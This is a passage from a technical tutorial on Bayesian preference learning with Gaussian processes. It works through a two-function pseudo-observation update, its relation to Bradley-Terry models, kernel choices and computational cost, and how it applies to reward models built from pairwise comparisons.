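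The lost tail matters less for predictions than it might appear from the table, because log-odds of 7 and 12 both mean a probability above 99.9%. The mean of p is 98.1% under the exact Beta(5.1, 0.1) and 98.0% when log-normals replace both Gammas. However, the replacement lowers the chance that p exceeds 99.9% from 61% to 12%.

The prior changes even more. Beta(0.1, 0.1) puts 64% of its probability on values of p below 1% or above 99%, but its Gaussian approximation puts only 3.6% there. A user who believes judges are nearly consistent and sets ε = 0.1 therefore gets a much milder prior than intended. At ε = 1, the Beta prior is flat, but the approximation peaks at one half. Wang and colleagues suggest using a different ε in the formulas if that gives a better match, and plotting the result. This adjustment has limited effect because the log-normal variance grows only with the logarithm of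 1/ε. Matching the 64% would require an ε of about 10⁻²¹.

### What "closed form" covers

The closed form applies only once the pseudo-observations have replaced the label, so the result is not the exact posterior under a logistic likelihood. To see how the Beta model relates to that likelihood, write the Beta(ε + s, ε) density as a function of the log-odds f, with p = σ(f). It is proportional to

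pˢ × (p(1 − p))^ε

The first factor is the logistic likelihood of s positive labels. The second factor approaches 1 as ε goes to zero, so a small ε brings the Beta distribution closer to the logistic likelihood. However, Bui notes that these sharper distributions are harder to approximate with a Gaussian. Like the probit likelihood, pˢ levels off for large f, while a Gaussian pseudo-observation has a peak and assigns lower likelihood to values on both sides of it.

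The next table shows how much the two updates differ at an isolated input with ε = 0.1. Both start from a Gaussian prior on the log-odds with mean 0 and variance 4.80, and both receive one positive label. The exact rows come from numerical integration with the likelihood pˢ.

| Label strength | Update | Mean log-odds | Variance | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | Exact logistic | 1.37 | 2.91 | 71% |
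| s = 1 | Two-function | 2.58 | 1.71 | 88% |
| s = 5 | Exact logistic | 2.65 | 1.79 | 89% |
| s = 5 | Two-function | 4.69 | 1.37 | 98% |

The two-function update is more confident than the exact update at both strengths, and with s = 1, one label has about the same effect as five identical labels under the exact update. Milios and colleagues similarly found that their method gave a narrower distribution over probabilities than ordinary Gaussian process classification. Its predictions were still well calibrated in their experiments, so the gap at a single isolated input may not carry over to a large data set.

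Repeated labels on the same input cause another problem. Suppose that a very large number of judges compare the same two answers and 70% prefer the first. If each label enters separately, with ε = 0.1 and s = 5, the mean of each function settles at a precision-weighted average of its two targets, which is 1.38 for f_α and 0.79 for f_β. The log-odds are then 0.59, which is a probability of 64%. More labels would not correct this, because the targets stay the same. Hobbhahn and Hennig describe a remedy for their single-function method that also works here, which is to add up the counts first and then convert the totals into one pseudo-observation per function. With n₁ positive and n₀ negative labels, the counts are ε + sn₁ and ε + sn₀, and the estimate approaches 70% as labels accumulate.

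## Computing the posterior of the difference

Once each label has its two pseudo-observations, the rest is ordinary Gaussian process regression, done once for f_α and once for f_β. Let a₁, …, aₙ be the labelled inputs, where aᵢ is a list of numbers representing an ordered pair of items and n now counts labels. The target and noise variance are m₁ and v₁ on the side that a label favours, where the count is ε + s, and m₀ and v₀ on the other side, where the count is ε. Both functions also have prior mean m₀ and prior variance v₀. An appendix by Wang and colleagues sets out the calculation in five steps.

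1. Build the n × n matrix K with entries k(aᵢ, aⱼ).
2. Build two columns of targets, y_α and y_β. A positive label puts m₁ in y_α and m₀ in y_β, and a negative label does the reverse.
3. Build two diagonal matrices of noise variances, D_α and D_β. A positive label puts v₁ in D_α and v₀ in D_β, and a negative label does the reverse.
4. Factorise K_α = K + D_α and K_β = K + D_β. The usual choice is the Cholesky factorisation, which writes a matrix as LLᵀ with L lower triangular, so that solving a system of equations takes only two rounds of substitution.
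5. Apply the regression formulas to each function at the inputs of interest. Subtract the mean of f_β from the mean of f_α, and add their covariances.

The result is a Gaussian process for the log-odds f, with mean μ_D and covariance k_D, where the subscript stands for the data:

μ_D(a) = k(a)ᵀ [K_α⁻¹(y_α − m₀**1**) − K_β⁻¹(y_β − m₀**1**)]

k_D(a, a′) = 2k(a, a′) − k(a)ᵀ (K_α⁻¹ + K_β⁻¹) k(a′)

Here **1** is a column of n ones, and k(a) is the column of prior covariances between the new input a and the labelled inputs.

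In the posterior mean, the column y_α − m₀**1** contains m₁ − m₀ for every positive label and zero for every negative one, while y_β − m₀**1** contains the reverse. Positive labels therefore raise f_α and negative labels raise f_β. The zeros hold each function near its prior mean where the judge gave the opposite label. The prior means of the two functions cancel, so before any labels are observed the log-odds are zero and the probability is one half.

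In the covariance, 2k(a, a′) is the prior covariance of the difference between two independent functions. The second term sums what we learn about each function from the data. K_α and K_β differ only on their diagonals, but this changes every entry of their inverses, and a user has to factorise both.

### One label at one input

With a single label at input a, every matrix is a single number. K is v₀, and for a positive label K_α is v₀ + v₁ and K_β is 2v₀. The formulas at a become

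μ_D = (m₁ − m₀) × v₀/(v₀ + v₁)

k_D = v₀v₁/(v₀ + v₁) + v₀/2

With ε = 0.1 and s = 5, m₁ − m₀ is 5.04 and the fraction v₀/(v₀ + v₁) is 2.40/2.58 = 0.93, which gives the mean of 4.69 and variance of 1.37 from the earlier example. With ε = s = 1, m₁ − m₀ is only 0.837 and the fraction is 0.63. The mean is then 0.528 and the variance is 0.256 + 0.347 = 0.602.

### From log-odds to a probability

Applying the logistic function to the mean log-odds of 4.69 gives 0.991, which is the median of the probability p. The predicted chance that the judge prefers the first item is the mean of p, which is lower because the log-odds are uncertain and the logistic curve flattens near 1. The integral for the mean has no elementary formula.

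One solution is to draw values of f from its Gaussian distribution, apply the logistic function to each and average the results. Milios and colleagues obtain class probabilities this way. In this example, a thousand draws give the average to within about 0.001. Since f is one-dimensional at a single input, numerical integration also works, and gives 0.983. For a probability that involves several inputs, such as the chance that one answer beats two others, the draws must come from the joint distribution with covariance k_D.

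The other solution is a formula:

P(positive label at a) ≈ σ(μ_D / √(1 + πk_D/8))

where k_D is short for k_D(a, a). *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) derives it in two steps. The first replaces σ(t) with Φ(t√(π/8)), which has the same value and slope at zero. The average of Φ over a Gaussian has an exact expression, in this case Φ(μ_D/√(8/π + k_D)). The second step turns Φ back into σ using the same match. It is optional, since computers evaluate Φ easily, but it improves the accuracy in practice, perhaps because the logistic function has thicker tails than Φ. In the example, stopping after the first step gives 0.991 and taking both gives 0.978, against the correct 0.983. Jayasinghe and colleagues use the same formula for win probabilities.

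We can compute an interval for p with no approximation beyond the Gaussian for f. The central 95% of the distribution of f runs from 2.40 to 6.98, and applying the logistic function to these endpoints gives a 95% interval for p from 0.917 to 0.999.

### Why the result misses the Beta distribution

The construction's target is Beta(ε + s, ε). For ε = 0.1 and s = 5, the Beta mean is 0.981, and the update comes close to it. For ε = s = 1, the Beta mean is 2/3, but the update gives 0.615 (0.617 with the formula).

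The gap arises because the update uses the prior twice. The pseudo-observations come from the counts ε + s and ε, which already include the prior count. The regression then combines the pseudo-observations with a Gaussian prior that represents the same ε. To see how much difference this makes, we can treat the pseudo-observations as the posterior, so that f has mean m₁ − m₀ and variance v₁ + v₀.

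| Quantity | ε = 0.1, s = 5 | ε = 1, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds from the two-function update (mean, variance) | 4.69, 1.37 | 0.53, 0.60 |
| Probability from the two-function update | 0.983 | 0.615 |
| Log-odds from the pseudo-observations alone (mean, variance) | 5.04, 2.58 | 0.84, 1.10 |
| Probability from the pseudo-observations alone | 0.980 | 0.665 |
| Mean of Beta(ε + s, ε) | 0.981 | 0.667 |

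Counting the prior once brings the probability for ε = s = 1 to within 0.002 of the target, so the log-normal approximation causes very little of the gap. Counting it twice pulls the mean towards zero and shrinks the variance. With ε = 0.1 and s = 5, these two changes nearly cancel in the probability, although the variance is only about half what it would otherwise be. With ε = s = 1, the prior has as much weight as the label, and the shift in the mean has the larger effect.

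Hobbhahn and Hennig give two algorithms for their single-function method, and only the first has the same duplication. It adds a small prior count to the data, converts the total into a Gaussian pseudo-observation and then applies a Gaussian process prior. The second uses the prior only once, because it converts the Gaussian process prior into counts, adds the data to those counts and converts the sum back.

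### How a label affects other inputs

Suppose input B lies one length-scale from input A under a squared-exponential kernel with prior variance v₀, so the prior correlation between a function's values at A and B is 0.61. The table gives the posterior of the log-odds at both inputs with ε = 0.1 and s = 5. The probabilities come from numerical integration.

| Labels | Log-odds at A (mean, variance) | Probability at A | Log-odds at B (mean, variance) | Probability at B |
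|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 4.80 | 50% | 0, 4.80 | 50% |
| A positive | 4.69, 1.37 | 98.3% | 2.85, 3.53 | 86.6% |
| A positive, B positive | 4.82, 1.24 | 98.6% | 4.82, 1.24 | 98.6% |
| A positive, B negative | 2.90, 1.12 | 92.2% | −2.90, 1.12 | 7.8% |

The mean at B after the first label is 0.61 times the mean at A. The variance at B falls from 4.80 to 3.53, much less than at A, because the reduction depends on the square of the correlation.

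The last two rows have the same inputs but different variances. Each label determines which function receives the precise observation, so the labels enter k_D through D_α and D_β. If both labels are positive, f_α gets two precise observations that largely duplicate each other, and f_β gets two vague ones. If the labels disagree, each function gets one precise observation, and the total variance at A is 1.12 instead of 1.24. The disagreement also lowers the mean from 4.82 to 2.90.

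### The cosine kernel

The prior requires a kernel with k(a, a) = v₀ = log(1/ε + 1) at every input. With a squared-exponential kernel, the user sets the prior variance to v₀, and only the length-scales remain free. Milios and colleagues instead choose the prior variance by maximising the marginal likelihood, and *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* (2026) learns a separate scale and extra noise parameter for each class. Separate scales would be awkward for comparisons, where "first item preferred" and "second item preferred" should be treated the same way.

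Wang and colleagues use a kernel that makes f_α and f_β linear in the features. Each unit in the next layer of a neural network computes a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, called the bias, so they append a 1 to the vector a and compare the longer vectors. They describe the result as a scaled cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and print it as

k(a, a′) = v₀ (aᵀa′ + 1) / (√(‖a‖ + 1) √(‖a′‖ + 1))

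where ‖a‖ is the length of a. This does not satisfy the constraint. Setting a′ = a gives v₀(‖a‖² + 1)/(‖a‖ + 1), which equals v₀ only if the length is 0 or 1. At length 10 it is 9.2 times v₀. With ε = 0.1, a prior this wide would put 49% of its probability on values of p below 1% or above 99%, compared with 3.6% for a prior with the intended variance. The version that Wang and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference has the same formula. Their expression for the equivalent linear features divides by ‖a‖ + 1 instead, which matches neither the printed kernel nor the constraint, and makes k(a, a) too small, by up to a half.

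The length of the extended vector is √(‖a‖² + 1), so the kernel that fits both the constraint and the verbal description is

k(a, a′) = v₀ (aᵀa′ + 1) / (√(‖a‖² + 1) √(‖a′‖² + 1))

The error may be only a typo. A user can check the kernel in any implementation, including the code that Google Research published for the method, by evaluating k(a, a) at a few inputs of different lengths and comparing the results with v₀.

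Unlike the squared-exponential kernel, this one depends only on the direction of the extended vector, so doubling the length of a has almost no effect if a is already long. A far-off input that points the same way as a labelled one has nearly the same log-odds, so distance alone does not restore the prior uncertainty. The correlation can also be negative. If a has length 10, the correlation between a function's values at a and −a is −0.98, so a positive label at a moves the log-odds at −a to −4.60.

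### A posterior over weights

A function that is linear in its features has a finite list of weights, and the same posterior can take the form of a distribution over them. Let d be the number of features and define

ψ(a) = √v₀ (a, 1) / √(‖a‖² + 1)

where (a, 1) is the column a with a 1 at the end. Then k(a, a′) = ψ(a)ᵀψ(a′), and f_α(a) = W_αᵀψ(a) + m₀, where the d + 1 weights in W_α have independent standard normal priors. The same holds for f_β with its own weights W_β. Let Ψ be the matrix whose n columns are ψ(a₁), …, ψ(aₙ). Wang and colleagues show that f(a) = Wᵀψ(a), where the posterior of W = W_α − W_β is Gaussian with mean u and covariance Σ:

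u = Ψ [K_α⁻¹(y_α − m₀**1**) − K_β⁻¹(y_β − m₀**1**)]

Σ = 2I − Ψ (K_α⁻¹ + K_β⁻¹) Ψᵀ

These are the formulas for μ_D and k_D with the new input's features factored out. At any input a, the log-odds have mean uᵀψ(a) and variance ψ(a)ᵀΣψ(a). A single draw of W from this distribution gives a function that assigns log-odds consistently to every possible input. Drawing W once is much easier than drawing thousands of correlated values to simulate one plausible judge over thousands of pairs.

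The formulas for u and Σ still contain n × n matrices. A standard identity for inverses replaces them with matrices whose size depends on d:

Σ_α = (I + Ψ D_α⁻¹ Ψᵀ)⁻¹ and u_α = Σ_α Ψ D_α⁻¹ (y_α − m₀**1**)

The formulas for f_β have the same form, so the difference has u = u_α − u_β and Σ = Σ_α + Σ_β. With these formulas, each label adds one term to a running sum, so the user can discard the label afterwards.

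### Why not use a single function?

It would be simpler to model f directly. The natural attempt gives f the prior variance 2v₀ and represents a positive label by one pseudo-observation, with target m₁ − m₀ and noise variance v₁ + v₀. For ε = 0.1 and s = 5, the target is 5.04 and the noise variance 2.58. The posterior mean is

5.04 × 4.80/(4.80 + 2.58) = 3.28

and the variance is 1.68. The two-function update gave 4.69 and 1.37 from the same ingredients.

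The two calculations differ because the noise variances v₁ and v₀ do. In the two-function update, f_α receives an observation with a noise variance of only 0.18 and moves 93% of the way to its target. The vague observation of f_β, with noise variance 2.40, has no influence on f_α. In the single-function version, the user sees only the difference of the two observations. The vague one contaminates the precise one, and f moves just 65% of the way. If both observations had the same noise variance v, then K_α and K_β would be equal, and the formula for μ_D would reduce to

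k(a)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ (y_α − y_β)

A single function with kernel 2k and noise variance 2v gives the same result, because the factors of 2 cancel, and the covariances also agree. With ε = s = 1, the noise variances are closer, at 0.41 and 0.69, and so are the results. The single function has mean 0.47 and variance 0.61, compared with 0.53 and 0.60.

Other single-function methods use different targets. For example, Williams and colleagues map the two class probabilities to a multiple of the log-odds. The table shows two others and the updates above, each applied to one positive label with the same Gaussian prior for the log-odds (mean 0, variance 4.80). Bui sets the target and noise variance to the exact mean and variance of the log-odds under Beta(ε + s, ε).

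| Update with ε = 0.1, s = 5 | Target | Noise variance | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two functions | 1.54 for f_α, −3.50 for f_β | 0.18 for f_α, 2.40 for f_β | 4.69 | 1.37 | 98% |
| One function, difference of the targets | 5.04 | 2.58 | 3.28 | 1.68 | 93% |
| One function, Hobbhahn and Hennig | 3.93 | 10.2 | 1.26 | 3.26 | 69% |
| One function, Bui's exact moments | 11.95 | 101.7 | 0.54 | 4.58 | 58% |
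| Exact logistic likelihood with s = 5 | none | none | 2.65 | 1.79 | 89% |

The difference of the targets comes closest to the exact logistic posterior here. The last two approximations stay close to the prior because their noise variances are far larger than the prior variance. Users of those methods would normally fit the kernel to the data, and a wider prior would give each label more influence on the posterior.

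Single targets can work well in practice. Bui fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and compared the standard logistic loss with squared-error losses built from three kinds of Gaussian target. Accuracy was 91.2% to 91.4% with the Gaussian targets and 91.3% with the standard loss. The Gaussian targets gave somewhat worse probabilities, with an average negative log-likelihood of 0.24 to 0.28, against 0.22 for the standard loss. Bui fitted one set of weights without a posterior, so the experiment tests the targets but not the uncertainty a Gaussian process would give with them.

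The two-function form is thus not generally more accurate. It follows from the Gamma construction, and it lets a label be precise about one function and vague about the other. The single-function version needs half as many factorisations and gives a more cautious response to each label.

### What the calculation costs

The table gives the number of operations for n labels and d features, leaving out constant factors. The middle column is for a kernel that takes about d operations to evaluate, and the last column applies only to linear functions, such as those from the cosine kernel.

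| Task | With n × n matrices | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Building the matrices | n²d | nd² |
| Factorising, once for each function | n³ | d³ |
| Mean at a new input | nd | d |
| Variance at a new input | nd + n² | d² |
| Numbers to store | n² + nd | d² |

For 200 comparisons and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, n³ is 8 million and d³ is about 69 billion, so the first form is better. For 100,000 comparisons and 1,000 features, n³ is 10¹⁵ and nd² is only 10¹¹, so the second form is better. The first form would also need 80 gigabytes to store the matrix K in double precision.

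Once the kernel, ε and s are fixed, the method needs no iteration and two matrix factorisations in total. Fitting the kernel's parameters requires two more for every candidate setting. The factorisations are numerically safe because the diagonals of K_α and K_β include noise variances of at least v₁, which makes both matrices invertible even when two labelled inputs coincide and K is singular.

The two-function update is not always faster than Laplace's approximation, because the matrices in Chu and Ghahramani's version of Laplace's method have one row per item instead of one per label. In the chatbot example, with 50 answers and 200 comparisons, one Newton step takes on the order of 50³ = 125,000 operations, and the two factorisations here take 16 million. Both are quick on a laptop. The two-function update has more of an advantage when labels arrive one at a time. Each new label adds one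 row to each Cholesky factor, which takes about n² operations, whereas Laplace's method has to search for the new peak.

Bui's experiments indicate the speed for a single function and a linear model. He used features from Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, and added 200 labelled film reviews one by one, choosing each based on the previous labels. A complete run took seconds on a standard laptop. He could not get approximate inference with the exact likelihood to work reliably and efficiently in the same setting.

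For large data sets with nonlinear kernels, the usual approach is to summarise the data with M representative inputs, called inducing points. This reduces the computation from order n³ to order nM². Milios and colleagues used between 200 and 500 inducing points on data sets with up to four million training examples. Their method was orders of magnitude faster than variational Gaussian process classification, an iterative method that also used inducing points. On three of the data sets, they used part of the time saved to add more inducing points, and their error rate fell below that of the slower method, still with much less computation. Existing software can handle the pseudo-observations because they are ordinary regression data with unequal noise. Bui notes that in GPyTorch, a widely used library, the method needs only a Gaussian likelihood with a fixed noise variance for each observation.

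## Entering pairs of items, and the link to Bradley-Terry

The two-function update computes the probability of a positive label as t_α/(t_α + t_β), where t_α and t_β are the exponentials of f_α and f_β. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with t_α as the strength of the first item and t_β as the strength of the second. So f_α and f_β are log-strengths, and they correspond to the scores u(x) and u(x′) in the Bradley-Terry model.

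Gamma distributions also appear in Bayesian treatments of the Bradley-Terry model itself. Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, give each item's strength an independent Gamma prior with count a and rate b, where the rate divides the variable, so that the mean is a/b. Their sampler alternates between two steps:

1. For each pair of items that met at least once, draw an auxiliary number Z from a Gamma distribution. Its count is the number of times the two met, and its rate is the sum of their current strengths.
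2. Draw each item's strength from a Gamma distribution whose count is a plus the item's wins, and whose rate is b plus the sum of the Z's for its pairs.

Each win adds one to the winner's count, just as a label of strength s = 1 adds one to the count of the side it favours. With only two items, the match is exact, and one win changes the distribution of the winner's chance of winning from Beta(a, a) to Beta(a + 1, a). With three or more items, each item has the same strength in all its comparisons. The posterior strengths are then no longer independent, which is why Caron and Doucet need a sampler.

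The two-function update avoids the sampler because it models log-strengths as two separate functions of the pair, f_α and f_β, rather than attaching a strength to each item. An answer can therefore have different log-strengths against different opponents. In a reward model, both scores come from one function u at two inputs, and similar answers have correlated scores. Treating the scores as independent drops the term −2k(x, x′) from the variance of their difference.

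The next table shows the effect of this, calculated from the formulas with ε = 0.1 and s = 5. These values give each function a prior variance v₀ of 2.40. The one-function columns use a utility function with prior variance v₀ and the single-function variant of the update, with target 5.04 and noise variance 2.58.

| Correlation between the two scores | Prior variance of log-odds, two independent functions | Prior variance, one utility function | Winner's chance in a rematch, two functions | Winner's chance in a rematch, one function |
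|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.80 | 4.80 | 98% | 93% |
| 0.61 | 4.80 | 1.89 | 98% | 86% |
| 0.95 | 4.80 | 0.24 | 98% | 60% |

The first row shows the difference between the two updates, and the rest comes from the correlation. If two answers differ by one comma, their scores are nearly equal, so a user should be fairly sure beforehand that the log-odds are close to zero. The independent functions have the same prior variance for these answers as for two unrelated ones, so one label moves the prediction to 98%.

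This follows from Wang and colleagues' rule that k(a, a) = v₀ at every input, which made sense for images. A utility function cannot satisfy the rule for all pairs, because the prior variance of the log-odds must shrink to zero as the two items become identical.

### Antisymmetry and transitivity

The function f(x, x′) is the log-odds that x beats x′. If the order of presentation doesn't affect the judge, the two items' chances of winning add up to 1, so f is antisymmetric, meaning f(x′, x) = −f(x, x′). Antisymmetry fails if judges favour whichever answer they read first. Caron and Doucet's version of Bradley-Terry for sports multiplies the home team's strength by a factor θ. The same factor could represent an advantage for the first answer, adding log θ to the log-odds that it wins, whichever of the two items comes first.

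Transitivity concerns three items. If x is more likely than not to beat y, and y is more likely than not to beat z, then x should be more likely than not to beat z. Bradley-Terry goes further and fixes the size of the third probability. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace this to a 1955 argument by the statistician I. J. Good, who required odds to multiply. If x beats y at odds of 3 to 1 and y beats z at 2 to 1, then x must beat z at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. In terms of log-odds,

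f(x, y) + f(y, z) = f(x, z)

Together with antisymmetry, this is enough to recover a utility function. If u(x) = f(x, r) for any fixed reference item r, then f(x, x′) = f(x, r) + f(r, x′) = u(x) − u(x′).

Individual labels can still form a cycle under Bradley-Terry, because judges are inconsistent. Hamilton and colleagues note that the condition on the odds holds exactly when a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x is as likely as the reverse cycle. A persistent excess of cycles in one direction is therefore evidence against the model.

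### The pair as the input

The most direct way to use a classifier is to concatenate the two items' embeddings and apply an ordinary kernel, such as the squared-exponential. This kernel measures how close two ordered pairs are, but it doesn't encode the fact that (x, x′) and (x′, x) are the same comparison.

This causes trouble when developers store each comparison as a chosen and a rejected answer and enter them in that order. Every label is then positive, so the targets for f_β all equal its prior mean and nothing in the data lowers the log-odds. Suppose x and x′ lie one length-scale apart, so the correlation between a function's values at the pair and at the swapped pair is exp(−1) = 0.37. After a single win by x, the formulas with ε = 0.1 and s = 5 give a 98% chance that x beats x′, but also a 74% chance that x′ beats x if the user enters the pair in reverse. More data of this kind make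 the problem worse, and the model ends up predicting that whichever item is entered first wins.

The usual fix is to enter each comparison twice, once in each order, with the label reversed. Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, describe this for classifiers in general. They also average the predictions for the two orders, because the augmented data encourage antisymmetry but don't guarantee it. They call the theoretical justification questionable and note the drawback of doubling the data. For the two-function update, doubling the number of labels multiplies the work in each factorisation by eight.

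The averaging is unnecessary for the two-function update if the kernel's value stays the same when the items in both of its input pairs are swapped. Swapping the items then exchanges the posteriors of f_α and f_β, so the mean log-odds change sign and the predicted probabilities for the two orders add up to 1. But a single function drawn from the posterior need not be antisymmetric. In the example, adding the second copy lowers the mean log-odds for x against x′ from 4.69 to 3.75, because the kernel still treats the two orders as similar inputs that should have similar labels.

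A classifier trained on both orders of each pair can still make intransitive predictions. Benavoli and Azzimonti tested this on a simulated person whose comfort depended on temperature and humidity, with 130 comparisons for training and 60 for testing. A Gaussian process classifier trained on both orders predicted 86% of the test comparisons correctly and a small neural network 85%, while a Gaussian process built on a utility function reached 95%. On triples where two training comparisons implied the third, the utility model always predicted the third correctly, and the two classifiers did so 94% of the time. The test favours the utility model because the simulated person did have a utility function, but it still measures how much accuracy a model can lose when it has to learn transitivity from 130 comparisons. A classifier on joined pairs also gives no score for a single answer.

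A better input is the difference of the embeddings, a = φ(x) − φ(x′), where φ(x) is the list of features of x. With a linear kernel and no constant term, the log-odds are wᵀa for some list of weights w. Swapping the items changes a to −a, which reverses the sign of the log-odds. The log-odds also equal u(x) − u(x′), where u(x) = wᵀφ(x) is the utility function. Every function drawn from the prior or the posterior therefore satisfies both conditions.

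Even so, the posterior depends on how the user enters the data. The table shows calculated results for one pair of items, with ε = 0.1, s = 5 and the kernel scaled so that k(a, a) = v₀. The last column is for the single-function variant on the same data.

| Data entered | Two functions: mean and variance of log-odds | One function: mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| One win for x over x′ | 4.69, 1.37 | 3.28, 1.68 |
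| Two wins, both entered as wins for the pair (x, x′) | 4.86, 0.89 | 3.97, 1.02 |
| Two wins, one entered as a loss for the pair (x′, x) | 8.77, 0.31 | 3.97, 1.02 |
| One win, entered in both orders | 8.77, 0.31 | 3.97, 1.02 |

The second and third rows contain the same evidence. In the second row, both precise pseudo-observations fall on f_α. The first moves f_α 93% of the way to its target, so the other adds little. In the third row, the loss for the swapped pair puts a precise pseudo-observation on f_β at −a. Since f_β is linear, raising it at −a lowers it by the same amount at a. Each function has its own precise observation, and the gap between them nearly doubles. The predicted chance of an upset is about 1 in 85 in the second row and 1 in 5,500 in the third.

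The last row has the same data as the third, because entering a comparison in both orders creates a win and a swapped loss. With this kernel, the second copy adds no information about the judge, but the update counts it as if it did. The single-function variant also counts the second copy, but there it has only the effect of one more win.

A user who wants the two-function update with feature differences can remove the ambiguity by always putting the winner first. All labels are then positive, so f_β keeps its prior mean everywhere and f_α alone determines the mean log-odds. Wins for x appear at a and wins for x′ at −a, so they pull f_α in opposite directions, as they should. The same convention ruins the model with an ordinary kernel on joined pairs, so the user has to choose the kernel first.

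Wang and colleagues append a constant 1 to each input. This suits activations, but when the inputs are differences, the constant represents an advantage for the first item. If a has length L, the correct version of their kernel gives a correlation of (1 − L²)/(1 + L²) between a function's values at a and −a. This is close to −1 for long vectors, but zero at L = 1 and positive below that. Many embeddings have length 1, and two such embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.9 differ by a vector of length 0.45. The correlation is then +0.67, so a win for x over x′ raises the log-odds for x′ over x to 3.13.

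Leaving out the 1 solves this problem. A user who suspects that position has a real effect can restore the constant with its own small prior variance. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors, as the cosine kernel does, causes a separate problem. The log-odds then depend only on the direction of a, so a tiny difference can produce the same odds as a large one, although each draw still ranks the items consistently.

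### Single items as inputs

A developer can classify single answers instead of pairs. Each comparison becomes two labels, a positive one for the winner and a negative one for the loser, and the log-odds that an answer wins serve as its score. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) propose this for reward models in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*. They reason that a developer who generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one needs only the correct order, because any increasing transformation of the true reward selects the same answer. They call this requirement order consistency.

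They justify splitting the pair by bounding the ordering error. A classifier that labels the winner positive and the loser negative has ordered the pair correctly, so it can fail on the pair only if it mislabels at least one of the two items. The probability of failure on pairs is therefore at most the sum of the error rates on winners and on losers, and making these error rates small makes the ordering error small. The bound is loose, though. If A beats B and B beats C, then B has one positive and one negative label, and no classifier can fit both, but a score that places B below A and above C orders both pairs correctly.

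The score estimates how often an item wins against the opponents it meets. For an item of strength t, the probability of winning is the average of t/(t + t′) over its opponents' strengths t′. That average rises with t, so the ranking is correct if all items' opponents come from the same pool. Sun and colleagues prove the weaker result that the log-odds of winning are at least the item's Bradley-Terry score minus a constant.

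Differences in opponents' strength can reverse the ranking. For example, four answers might have true scores of C = 1.5, A = 1, B = 0 and D = −0.5, with judges comparing only A with C, B with D, and C with D, many times each.

| Comparison | Probability that the first wins |
|---|---|
| A against C | 38% |
| B against D | 62% |
| C against D | 88% |
| A against B (never made) | 73% |

A wins 38% of its comparisons and B wins 62%, so a classifier of single answers ranks B above A. Bradley-Terry recovers the right order from the same data: A is 0.5 below C, C is 2 above D, and B is 0.5 above D, so A is 1 above B. The single-function variant, whose targets do not adapt to the win rates, puts A 1.37 above B when there are many labels. Features make such reversals less likely if they let the classifier pool answers that were compared with different opponents, but they do not help when the strong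 opponents are concentrated in one region of the feature space.

Even with a common pool of opponents, the difference between two scores is not the log-odds of one item beating the other. Suppose half the opponents have a true score of 2 and half have −2. An item with a true score of 1 wins 61% of the time, which is log-odds of 0.45, and an item with a true score of −1 has log-odds of −0.45. The difference of 0.90 corresponds to a 71% chance that the better item beats the other, but the true chance is 88%.

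Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. Six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and a fine-tuned version of each) wrote responses to prompts from two public data sets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. The researchers scored the responses with an existing reward model and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the gap in scores. They varied β to change the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. They then trained a Bradley-Terry neural network, a classifier with the same architecture and a classifier made of decision trees, all on embeddings of the responses. To evaluate these three models, they used each to choose the best of 500 responses to new prompts and recorded the reward model's score for the chosen response.

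The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry at the default setting, where close to 30% of the labels were wrong, and they stayed ahead as the number of comparisons rose from 5,000 to 40,000. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so a wrong model of the labels cannot explain the result at high noise. Sun and colleagues suggest that the average chance of winning varies less than the chance of winning a particular comparison, and is therefore easier to learn from noisy data. A Gaussian process prior also limits the influence of noise, and none of the three models had one, so the classifiers' advantage may not carry over to models that do.

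In another experiment, they paired responses to different prompts, which improved all three kinds of reward model. The researchers attribute the gain to variety, since it was largest when the two responses to a prompt were of similar quality. When they paired the two middle-ranked of ten responses to the same prompt, the resulting reward models often failed to improve on the base model. Random pairing across prompts also means that every response is compared against the same pool of responses, which the single-item method needs, but this cannot be the main reason for the gain because the Bradley-Terry models improved too.

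With the two-function update, entering single items takes less computation than entering pairs if the user pools each item's wins and losses before converting them. The matrices then have one row per item, so there are 50 rows instead of 200 in the chatbot example. Pooling also makes entry order irrelevant. However, the posterior variance is less trustworthy with single items than with pairs, because the update treats the winner's and loser's labels as independent evidence even though one determines the other.

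### One utility function with the preference kernel

The third approach puts the Gaussian process prior on the utility function and works out what it implies for pairs. If u has kernel k, then f(x, x′) = u(x) − u(x′) is a Gaussian process over pairs with the kernel

k_pref((x, x′), (y, y′)) = k(x, y) + k(x′, y′) − k(x, y′) − k(x′, y)

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues derived this preference kernel in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) and used it to show that Chu and Ghahramani's model is ordinary Gaussian process classification with a special kernel. Any method for classification therefore also works for comparisons. Setting k(x, y) = φ(x)ᵀφ(y) gives the linear kernel on feature differences, while a squared-exponential k allows the utility function to be nonlinear.

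The kernel guarantees both conditions before any data are observed. The function's values at (x, x′) and (x′, x) have a correlation of exactly −1. Benavoli and Azzimonti show that the 3 × 3 covariance matrix for (x, y), (y, z) and (x, z) has rank 2, so the third value is always the sum of the first two. Functions that violate either condition have zero prior probability, and therefore zero posterior probability whatever the data.

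The kernel alone does not make entry order irrelevant, as the linear case showed. That also requires an update that treats wins and losses as mirror images, which the single-function variant does. For comparison i, between xᵢ and xᵢ′, set yᵢ to m₁ − m₀ if xᵢ won and to m₀ − m₁ if it lost, and use the noise variance v₀ + v₁ throughout. Let K_pref be the matrix of preference-kernel values between the comparisons, and compute

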